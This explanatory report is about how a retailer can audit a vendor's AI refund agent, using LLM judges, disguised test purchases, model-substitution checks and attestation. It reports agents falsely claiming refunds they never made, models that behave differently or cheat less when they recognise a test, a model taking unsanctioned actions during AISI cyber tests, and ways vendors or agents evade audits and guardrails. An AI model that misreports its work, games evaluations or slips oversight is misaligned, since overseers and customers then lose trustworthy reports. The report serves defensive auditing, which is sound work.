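In the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 9 percentage points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the AI judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated it 17.8 points higher. Both agents are old, but the reason for the disagreement is still relevant. The policy told agents not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and the judge often cited it when rejecting conversations in which Claude had succeeded. The database check ignored the rule. The judge was arguably enforcing the policy correctly,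 so the retailer should tell its judge exactly which rules count towards the refund claim. Otherwise, the judge could count hundreds of correct refunds as wrong because of a harmless habit.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) explains why a judge's error rates on one agent don't apply to another, even if the judge can't identify the agent. Some trajectories are harder to judge than others, and agents differ in how many of the harder ones they produce. The paper cites an earlier analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest web-browsing trajectories but only 18% to 48% among the longest. If a new version of the retailer's agent asks customers more questions, its conversations get longer and the judge's old error rates no longer apply.

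Applied to refunds, the paper's protocol would work like this:

1. The retailer freezes one version of the agent, and the judge grades all of its decisions.
2. People grade a random pilot sample in which every decision has a known chance of selection.
3. The retailer uses the pilot to find where the judge's verdict is a poor guide to the human one, such as in long conversations.
4. People grade a second random sample with more of those decisions, though every kind keeps some chance of selection.
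5. A simple statistical model predicts the human verdict on every decision from the judge's verdict and features such as length. The retailer then corrects these predictions using the human grades. A graded decision that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times in the correction, because it stands in for nine others that nobody graded.

In simulations with four agents, 95% intervals contained the true success rate 94% to 95% of the time when based on random human audits, but only 1.6% of the time when based on a single pair of judge error rates. If nobody has graded a certain kind of decision, the protocol reports a range of possible rates instead of a single figure. The main results come from partly synthetic data, and the researchers have not yet run the protocol on real agents with live judges. Li's results on recorded agent runs support the same advice.

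*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) lists what anyone reporting a judge's results should disclose, including the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, the number of human-labelled cases used to estimate them, and whether those cases came from the system under test or were shared with other systems. The retailer can require the same disclosures in its contract.

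### Agents that report success without achieving it

The agent's own messages can mislead a judge. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents built on eight model families. In 45% to 48% of the failed airline and retail conversations, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. One told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it.

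Five judges, each tried with several sets of instructions, were poor at telling these false claims from real successes. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when Advani gave some of them the full task specification. If reviewers had time to read 10% of the conversations, they would have found 13% of the false claims by using the best judge to choose which to read, and 72% by using a simple classifier based on word patterns, although half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The classifier also did much worse when trained on airline conversations and used on retail ones, or the reverse, so the retailer would have to train it on its own labelled examples.

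Advani found that judges treated confident language as evidence of success. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may be harder to mislead with such language. Li randomly varied whether three newer judges saw a coding agent's final message, and seeing it did not make them accept more failed fixes on average. But those judges could also read the code, whereas a judge that sees only a refund conversation has little evidence besides the agent's own claims.

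The retailer's check of the log against the payment ledger shows whether a refund happened, so it doesn't need a judge for that. The same check can also cover every refund the agent promises in a message. The judge can then assess only whether the refund was right under the policy, which the ledger doesn't show.

### How a vendor could game the judge

A vendor with access to the judge can try thousands of versions of the agent's instructions and keep whichever scores best. The agent may learn to cite the returns policy in every message without applying it more accurately. Wording alone can change a verdict. In a small test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, which changed the verdicts of both judges and classifiers in about 20% to 25% of cases. Bodhwani and colleagues warn particularly against tuning an agent to a satisfaction score, because the score can rise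 without the agent solving more problems.

The retailer should therefore keep the judge's model and instructions secret and change them from time to time. It should also withhold the judge's individual verdicts, since a vendor that collected enough of them could build a close imitation of the judge. To help the vendor fix real errors, the retailer can send it the cases that people have confirmed as wrong.

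A judge supplied by the vendor, like the one Zendesk uses to verify its own resolutions, gives the vendor even more control, because the vendor can choose the model, the instructions and the threshold for failing a doubtful case. The judge may also favour agents built on related models. Bodhwani and colleagues found that a Claude judge rated Claude-based agents about 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale than a GPT judge did, after adjusting for the difference in the judges' strictness. Li found only mixed evidence of this bias, but the retailer can easily avoid it by using a judge built on a different company's model. If the retailer has to rely on the vendor's judge, its own staff should grade a random sample of the decisions that the judge passed.

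A vendor could also behave well while the retailer measures the judge's error rates, then change the agent. Human labels from earlier versions should therefore not count toward a new one, and the retailer should treat an unannounced change in the logged version fingerprint as a new version.

The judge can also change, because the company that provides its model may update it. When Li resubmitted 100 code fixes to the same three judges, they repeated their earlier verdicts only 86% to 91% of the time, though some of the changed verdicts may be ordinary randomness. The retailer can rerun a fixed set of human-graded cases each month to detect a large change in the judge. It still needs people to grade new cases, because the old ones don't show how the judge handles a new agent's mistakes.

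The vendor may object to penalties from a secret judge. The contract can address this by counting only errors that a person has confirmed, and by letting the agreed reviewer settle disputes using the trajectory, the returns policy and the payment ledger.

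## Testing the live service with disguised requests

Graders and AI judges can check only the situations that customers create. Suppose four customers in a month ask the retailer's agent to refund a different card from the one used to pay, as a thief would, and the agent handles all four requests correctly. By the same calculation as for any clean sample, its failure rate in this situation could still be as high as 53%. The retailer would need 60 clean cases to bring the upper bound below 5%, which would take 15 months at four a month.

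It can instead create the cases itself, as shops do when they hire mystery shoppers. An auditor uses ordinary customer accounts to put requests with known right answers to the live agent:

1. The auditor lists situations that could be costly and rarely appear in the logs, and writes down the correct decision for each case before sending anything.
2. It recruits people who buy goods with their own names, cards and addresses, several weeks before the tests.
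3. They write to the agent at normal times of day, in words adapted from past customers' messages. No two use the same script.
4. The auditor checks each result in the trajectory and the payment ledger.
5. It reports the failure rate separately for each situation and keeps these results out of the monthly error rate.

The test should include honest customers as well as thieves, so that an agent can't pass by refusing everyone. For example, someone whose old card has expired may be entitled to a refund on a new one after an identity check. The scripts should also specify how many times the tester asks, because an agent that refuses a request once may grant it the third time.

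### Aiming tests where the logs are thin

Logs also have gaps when the vendor changes the agent, because they record what the old version did. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) calls these gaps "audit blind spots", which are situations that the new version will often reach but the logs rarely contain. The paper proposes filling them with a small number of extra test runs, or probes.

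For each combination of a situation and an action, let d be its share of the new version's work and q its share of the evidence. The method chooses probes that make this sum as small as possible:

Ψ = Σ d² / q

The sum is 1 when the evidence matches the agent's work exactly. It grows without limit as the evidence about a task the agent often does approaches zero.

Suppose a new version of the retailer's agent lets customers keep cheap items when it gives a refund. It will do this in 10% of its decisions, but only 10 of the 10,000 logged decisions are of this kind. The sum is 0.9²/0.999 + 0.1²/0.001, or about 10.8. Adding 100 probes of this kind lowers it to about 1.7, while adding 100 ordinary decisions leaves it almost unchanged. The method works in rounds, usually three. In each round, it uses the data collected so far to predict which situations the new version will encounter, then picks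 probes that can reach the ones with little data.

Chosen probes made the estimates much more accurate when the logs were a poor match for the new agent. One experiment estimated an agent's score in a simulated grid of 15 squares, where the true score was about 3. With 100 logged runs alone, the average squared error was 8.8. Adding five chosen probes cut it to 0.085, compared with 0.744 for five runs of the new agent and 8.5 for five random probes. Collecting more logs helped far less, as 500 logged runs without probes still gave an error of 5.7. In a driving simulator based on real traffic records, 50 probes cut the typical error from 0.038 to 0.011, while 50 runs of the new driving system cut it only to 0.023. In both experiments, running the new system 200 times was almost as good as using 200 probes.

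A mystery shopper can't use the method as it stands, because the auditor must know how likely the agent is to choose each action and must control the actions during a probe. A shopper controls only the customer's side of the conversation. The method also estimates average performance, so it would use few probes on rare disasters, and Li and colleagues leave the worst outcomes to future work. The retailer can still use the principle to divide its tests among common situations, but it has to choose the rare ones itself, according to how much damage a failure would do.

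### When the vendor recognises the tester

Disguised tests are useful only while the vendor can't tell them from real requests. Volkswagen, for example, cheated on emissions tests that its cars could recognize. In its September 2015 notice of violation to the company, the US Environmental Protection Agency described engine software that detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The cars met the limits during tests but emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

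Uber used software called Greyball to single out people who were testing its service. The city of Portland, Oregon, reported in 2017 that the company had tagged 17 riders' accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials. In December 2014, Uber used the software to deny 29 ride requests from city enforcement officers who were trying to catch the company operating illegally.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent case. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements they found, which made the service look cleaner to the regulators without Meta checking all its advertisers.

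A vendor of customer-service agents could detect a retailer's tests by looking for new accounts, addresses near an auditor's office, or several people asking about the same obscure rule. The retailer can check for special treatment by sending similar cases through two sets of accounts, one declared to the vendor and one disguised. Suppose the agent makes two errors in 200 declared cases and 12 in 200 disguised ones. If the service treated both sets alike, a split this favourable to the declared accounts would occur less than 1% of the time.

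The vendor may also have recognised the disguised accounts, in which case the agent would do equally well on both sets. The retailer should therefore compare the disguised cases with similar cases from real customers in the production records. If the agent is wrong in 1% of disguised cases but 6% of comparable real ones, either the test cases were too easy or the vendor recognised them.

### How few altered answers can hide a failing

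Godinot and colleagues calculated how much a vendor has to change to pass an audit that it can recognise. They studied classifiers, systems that only assign a label such as "approve" or "refuse", and audits that compare the approval rates of two groups. Suppose the permitted gap is five percentage points, and the auditor submits 200 cases from each group. The classifier would approve 120 people in one group and 108 in the other, a gap of six points. By changing two approvals to refusals, the vendor brings the gap down to five points and passes. In general, the number of changes it needs is at least:

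(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group in the audit

The auditor can include check queries, for which it already knows the answer that ordinary users get. If the vendor alters even one of these, the auditor detects the manipulation. The chance of this is:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

- n is the number of queries in the audit;
- m is the number of answers that the vendor alters;
- k is the number of check queries;
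- q is the probability that a check query looks like any other query to the vendor.

With 400 queries, two altered answers, 50 check queries and a q of 0.8, the chance of detection is 18%. Raising it to 95% would take about 750 check queries, more queries than the whole audit contains. But if the vendor had to alter 20 answers, the same 50 check queries would detect the tampering 87% of the time. An auditor therefore wants to force the vendor to alter more answers.

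The researchers' protocol does this by hiding which answers the auditor checks. The vendor and the auditor agree on a long list of cases, and the vendor answers all of them and commits to its answers with a cryptographic fingerprint. The auditor then fetches the answers to a random subset of the cases by private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch a database record without the database's owner learning which one. This is fast enough to be practical, as fetching an answer from a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds.

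In one experiment with US records used to predict reoffending, a dishonest provider tried to hide half of the gap between racial groups. It had to alter 39 answers when it knew which 1,389 cases the auditor would check, but 156 when the auditor drew those cases secretly from a list of 2,778. With 50 check queries, secret selection raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90%. It helped much less where one group was small. In a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller group made up about 8% of cases, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

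These figures assume a cautious provider that removes the entire gap because it doesn't know which cases the auditor will draw. A provider willing to risk failing could alter only 78 answers, enough to reduce the gap across the whole list to the permitted level. Its chance of being detected would still be 68%, and it would pass the fairness test only about half the time. Hiding the audit set therefore still helps, but partly by making cheating unreliable.

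An earlier paper, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), describes a different defence. The auditor privately collects cases with known right answers and becomes suspicious if the vendor's answers differ from these too often. The paper proves that this fails if the vendor knows which answers the auditor expects, because the vendor can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. A retailer that takes its test cases from a public benchmark has this problem.

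A vendor can cheat even when the test cases are private. A system the vendor hasn't tampered with still makes mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate some wrong answers, and the vendor can hide its changes among them. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, a vendor could typically conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The experiments tried audits of up to 5,000 queries. In one of the four examples shown, judging whether a person was smiling, larger audits left almost no room to cheat because good models rarely get this wrong. In the other three, the vendor could still conceal some unfairness. Refund decisions should be closer to the smiling task if the returns policy is clear, which is another reason to settle ambiguous rules before testing.

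### What changes when the system is an agent

Knowing the right answers helps an auditor less when the vendor wants to hide its agent's errors. In a fairness audit, the vendor may have to give wrong answers to make two groups look equal, and the auditor can spot them. In a refund audit, the vendor can have staff correct the agent's mistakes on the test accounts, so its answers match the auditor's more closely. To detect these corrections, the retailer has to know how the agent handles ordinary customers' requests, including the mistakes it makes. It can learn this by comparing declared and disguised accounts, or from the production records.

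An agent may also answer the same request differently on different occasions, so one mismatch doesn't prove manipulation. If two identical requests get different decisions 3% of the time, a test of 50 pairs has a 78% chance of producing at least one mismatch without any manipulation. The retailer should therefore compare error rates over many cases. It also needs a separate account and order for each attempt, because the first refund changes the information available to the agent the next time.

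The two studies count altered answers, which underestimates how easily an agent's vendor could cheat. The vendor can send every suspected tester to a more capable model instead of correcting answers one at a time. Detecting this substitution calls for separate technical checks.

Hiding the audit set is also harder with conversations. A vendor can't answer a list of conversations in advance, because each customer message depends on the agent's previous reply. The protocol could work for single decisions if the retailer sent complete case files. It might send 8,000 old files, receive a refund decision for each, and grade a secret sample of 400. If its contract entitled it to all the answers, the retailer wouldn't need private retrieval, which is useful when the vendor wants to stop an auditor from learning answers outside the sample.

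### When the model recognises the test

Even if the vendor is honest, the underlying model may detect a test. The vendor can look at accounts, payment cards and network addresses, while the model usually has only the conversation and the results of its tools. A tester with a convincing purchase history may therefore get past the vendor but write a request so artificial that the model detects the test. If an auditor sends a real customer's message from its own office, the model may treat it as ordinary use, but the vendor may recognise the auditor's network address.

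Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own analysis linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts.

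A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose changed its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose changed them in the opposite direction. A model that misunderstands a test's purpose may therefore fail it while behaving acceptably with customers.

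Tests can also make a model look better than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had an opportunity to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The line also hinted at what the test measured, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement didn't.

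Test awareness could skew the results in either direction, so the retailer should make its test cases as ordinary as possible. Adapting real customers' messages is a good start, since Williams and colleagues found that replayed conversations seldom looked like tests to a model. The tester should also keep the small talk, spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and avoid putting the trap in the first sentence.

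### Permission, harm and cost

Many online services forbid false accounts, automated requests or attempts to get around their safeguards. The retailer can avoid most of these restrictions by having the vendor agree to disguised tests in the contract. The clause should specify who may test, how often and on which systems, and should bar the vendor from suspending the testers' accounts or suing them. It shouldn't require advance notice of individual tests. The vendor can reasonably insist that testers stay out of other clients' data and don't overload the service.

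An outside researcher without such a contract faces more legal risk. In May 2022, the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the main federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research. It also said that breaking a website's terms, such as by creating fictional accounts on a hiring site, isn't enough by itself for a federal charge. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing the accounts, and other countries have their own laws. Having real people test under their own names avoids some of these problems, including at banks, which don't allow accounts in invented names.

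Testers also need protection from the retailer's fraud department, which may report them to the police for requesting refunds they aren't owed. The auditor can give each tester a signed letter of authorisation and keep a sealed list of the test cases. If the auditor sends the vendor a cryptographic hash of that list beforehand, it can later prove which requests were tests, and nobody can pass off a real fraud as a test.

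Tests on a live service can harm people who never agreed to take part. AISI learned this when it tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test designs before resuming most of its work.

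A refund test is much less dangerous, but a false complaint about a missing parcel could still get a delivery driver disciplined. The auditor should avoid cases that accuse a real person or call out emergency services, cap the amount at stake, and have someone ready to reverse each action. The most harmful requests should be tested in a copy of the system, even though the vendor or the model may find it easier to recognise this as a test.

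Testing one situation takes a buyer a modest amount of time and money. If each of 60 cases takes 20 minutes to run and check, the work takes 20 hours, plus the time to set up the accounts. The buyer also has to pay for the goods. Testing 20 situations this thoroughly would take 400 hours, so the retailer has to choose which ones to test.

Several buyers of the same agent could share the testing. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors keep their queries private and exchange only counts of the results. But an auditor may be working for the vendor. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones could make an unfair model appear fair by inventing their counts. The paper's defence collects the results in rounds and gives less weight to any auditor whose reports are inconsistent between rounds. With it, clearly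 unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, though models close to the fairness limit remained hard to judge. The scheme assumes that the vendor can't distinguish the auditors' queries from ordinary traffic, so each buyer would still have to disguise its queries.

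## Confirming that the running system is the one that was checked

Suppose the retailer's agent has passed its shadow run, monthly samples and disguised tests. Those results apply to the version that was running at the time. If the vendor later switches to a cheaper model, the retailer's results will be for a system its customers no longer use.

### What can change after a check

An agent's behaviour depends on several parts, and the vendor or one of its suppliers can change any of them:

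- the model;
- its compression, also called quantization, which stores the numbers that make up the model (its weights) less precisely so that it costs less to run;
- the software and hardware that run the model;
- the system prompt, meaning the agent's standing instructions, and settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers;
- the tools the agent can use and its permissions;
- the documents it looks things up in, such as the returns policy.

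In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. The causes were three changes to the product built around the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the company lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March to reduce delays, and introduced a bug on 26 March while trying to make the product more efficient. On 16 April, Anthropic also instructed the agent to be less wordy, which, combined with other changes to its instructions, made its code worse. The models that other companies rent directly from Anthropic were unaffected, so testing them would not have revealed the problems. Anthropic's own tests missed them too. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from the public, that the bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and that the tests were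 too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

A finding should therefore include the version it applies to. "Two errors in 628 refund decisions" means little without the model, the fingerprints of the instructions and settings, the list of tools and permissions, and the date of the returns policy. The retailer's contract already requires the vendor to log most of this. But the vendor writes the log, so the retailer needs a way to check it.

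### Model substitution

Vendors have more reason to hide model substitution than any other change. It means serving a different model from the one promised, or an altered version of it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives saving money as the obvious motive, but a vendor may also reroute requests because the promised model is overloaded.

Substitution appears to be common among some resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it, and audited 24 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites its result that 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) failed an identity check. In one case, a service selling GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. Such tests can't prove which model is running,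 and these resellers are not typical software vendors, so the 45.8% figure doesn't show how likely the retailer's own vendor is to cheat.

Asking the agent which model it runs on doesn't help. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family but gave their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to claim another name. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style could tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, when it had to distinguish a model from its own compressed version.

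### Comparing the service with a trusted copy

An auditor who has a genuine copy of the promised model can compare the two statistically. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do it like this:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the live service, once each.
2. The trusted copy answers every prompt 100 times.
3. The auditor scores each answer by how surprising the copy finds its wording. At every token (a word or part of one), the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer used.
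4. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the live answer's score falls among the copy's 100 scores, as a number r between 0 and 1.
5. If both are the same model, the 100 values of r should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, the service is probably running something else.

To measure the bunching, the auditor sorts the n values from smallest to largest and calculates:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

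Here (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th value would fall if the values were evenly spaced. The auditor concludes that the models differ if ω² is above the threshold it would exceed by chance only 5% of the time.

The prompts look like normal traffic, and each goes out only once, so a provider can't easily recognise the test. But the provider can still answer some requests with the real model and others with a substitute, so Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by the substitute from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rates. The test caught hidden instructions to ignore safety rules 86% to 90% of the time. It caught 4-bit compression 39% to 64% of the time, but the milder 8-bit kind only 5% to 13% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

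The test also requires the model's weights, so it works only for models whose developers publish them. If the retailer's vendor uses a closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI, the auditor can't run a copy.

### Watching for changes over time

Without a copy, an auditor can still compare a service with its own past behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which show how close each one came to being chosen. These numbers wobble slightly from one request to the next, partly because the computer processes several customers' requests together. The auditor therefore averages them over a number of requests in each of two periods and calculates:

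S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

To test whether S is larger than normal random variation would produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the requests between the two periods and recalculates S each time. If the real value exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the service has changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks of a model at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 or more for the two older methods it was compared with.

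Because the checks are cheap, the researchers could watch 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of what had changed, so they flagged only large, sudden shifts and probably missed smaller ones. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

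Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. A provider could also learn to recognise the "x" requests, or refuse them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made this kind of check more expensive there.

Members of the same group then developed a method that needs only the model's ordinary replies. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. They set the model's randomness to its minimum, send each of many short prompts three times, and keep those that get more than one answer. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every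 time.

To monitor an endpoint, the researchers record 50 replies to each of five border inputs, then collect three new replies to each at every check. If an input's two tokens are still tied and equally likely, its three new replies will all match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, so that result suggests the endpoint has changed.

The researchers searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found border inputs on up to 78% of them. They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier, separate list once a day for 23 days, and eight of these showed a lasting change. For one of the eight, a public changelog confirmed that on 29 January Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model about twice the size. Eight of 53 is a higher rate of change than in the earlier study, but the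 researchers chose cheap endpoints and used a different test, so the difference doesn't show that changes have become more common.

A third approach uses a fixed set of plain-language prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the spread of replies with a baseline. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, different serving software and 8-bit compression in the first comparison after each change. A slight change in the randomness setting took 18 comparisons to detect. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

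All these methods are less reliable when only some requests go to a different system. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested open-weight models in conversations where a middleman replaced some or all of the model's replies with another model's. After eight replies, its test detected the substitution every time when all eight came from the substitute, 78% of the time when half did, and about 35% of the time when a quarter did. Accidental faults can also affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

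### The same model on different hosts: the Kimi Vendor Verifier

A provider can run exactly the promised model and still deliver a worse agent. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone can host them. After complaints that Kimi used tools less reliably on some hosts, the company built a public test. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and to Moonshot's own service, then measures two things:

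- whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's;
- what share of its tool calls are valid, meaning that they have the fields and format that the tool requires.

The first measure combines precision (the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made) with recall (the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

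A model's output is partly random, so even Moonshot's service scored only about 84% on average when compared with itself. Moonshot therefore accepts a score of 80% or more for the model in this table. The table shows some of the results from 15 November 2025.

| Host | Tool calls made | Share valid | Agreement on when to call (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | about 84% with itself |
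| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

On Groq, the model's tool calls were all valid, but it often made them on different requests than it did on Moonshot's service. On Together, it called tools at about the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls were malformed. On Nebius, it made only half as many calls as it should have. A refund agent with that fault might tell customers their money was on its way without instructing the payment system to send it. These results are a year old, and the hosts may have fixed the problems since.

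Such faults often come from the software around the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results with vLLM, a popular program for running models. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The program had been leaving out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, garbling some earlier messages, and rejecting calls whose labels were slightly unusual. Fixing the formatting raised valid calls to about 1,000. In most of the remaining errors, the model called tools that weren't available for that request. Moonshot's service prevents this with an extra filter.

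Moonshot released a broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the verifier has six checks: one on settings, two on images, and one each on long answers, tool calls and programming. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each. Half of the original tool-call requests are public. A dishonest host could recognise those and answer them with a better system, so the test is more useful for finding honest mistakes than deliberate cheating.

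### Remote attestation

Outside tests can only infer what is running from how it behaves. Remote attestation provides more direct evidence, because the computer's hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded. (It has nothing to do with an accountant's attestation.) It relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the steps:

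1. When the enclave loads a program, the hardware calculates a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The program processes a request and calculates a second hash, from the request and the answer.
3. The hardware signs both hashes with a key that the operator can't extract.
4. The customer checks the signature against the hardware or cloud company's public certificate, compares the measurement with one calculated from the published program, and recalculates the second hash from the request and answer.

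If the operator changes a line of the program or a word of the answer, one of these checks fails.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to connect an audit to the model that customers later use. The provider sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted test questions and grading software. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the questions and the software to the score. This statement goes into a public register. Later, the enclave that serves customers compares the hash of its loaded model with the registered hash, and does not run if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the request, the answer and the audit score.

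This would settle the retailer's question about the model, but the prototype was far too slow for customer service. It ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens a second, so a 100-token reply would take 54 seconds. A graphics chip without an enclave produced 202 tokens a second. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the prototype and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

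The design also lets a provider audit a compressed model and then serve the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. The record doesn't show that the two behave alike, so the retailer should ask that the audited and served models have the same hash.

Jin and colleagues apply attestation to a guardrail, software that checks an agent's messages or actions and blocks unsafe ones. Their system proves that a particular public guardrail ran before the agent replied, while the rest of the agent stays secret. It detected all 210 simulated attempts at tampering and added about 34% to response times. But they warn against treating the proof as evidence that the agent is safe, for several reasons:

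- The guardrail makes mistakes. One that they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content.
- The developer can study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it.
- The enclave doesn't measure the agent itself, which might exploit a flaw in the surrounding program to skip the guardrail.

In the experiments, the agent also sent its requests to GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's computers. The enclave could show which service the program was written to contact, but not which model answered. The retailer's vendor would have the same problem if it rented its model, unless the supplier also offered attestation. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, some of which need physical access to the machine, so the reliability of the proof depends on the hardware and the people who look after it.

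### What a buyer of a finished agent can use

The retailer can see its agent's messages and tool calls but can't query the underlying model directly. It can't request a single token, reduce the randomness of the model's output or read log probabilities, and the vendor's instructions affect every reply.

Two recent tests identify models by how they use tools. In one, Wang and colleagues offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and record which one it picks. Using 20 such choices, each repeated 50 times, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of models. When an honest provider added its own system prompt, the test raised a false alarm 7% of the time, compared with 53% for the rank-based test. But the tester has to decide which tools the model is offered, so the test suits an auditor with access to the underlying model.

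In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) ask an agent to copy an awkward string of characters into a tool's input, then watch how it garbles the string and tries to repair the error. The test identified the right model out of six in 96% of trials with 50 strings, and in 92.8% with ten. The retailer can see its agent's tool inputs, so it could try this. However, the six models are old, the method can pick only from a list of candidates, and it assumes that the tools and the software for retrying failed calls haven't changed. A customer-service agent may also refuse to copy a nonsense string into an order form.

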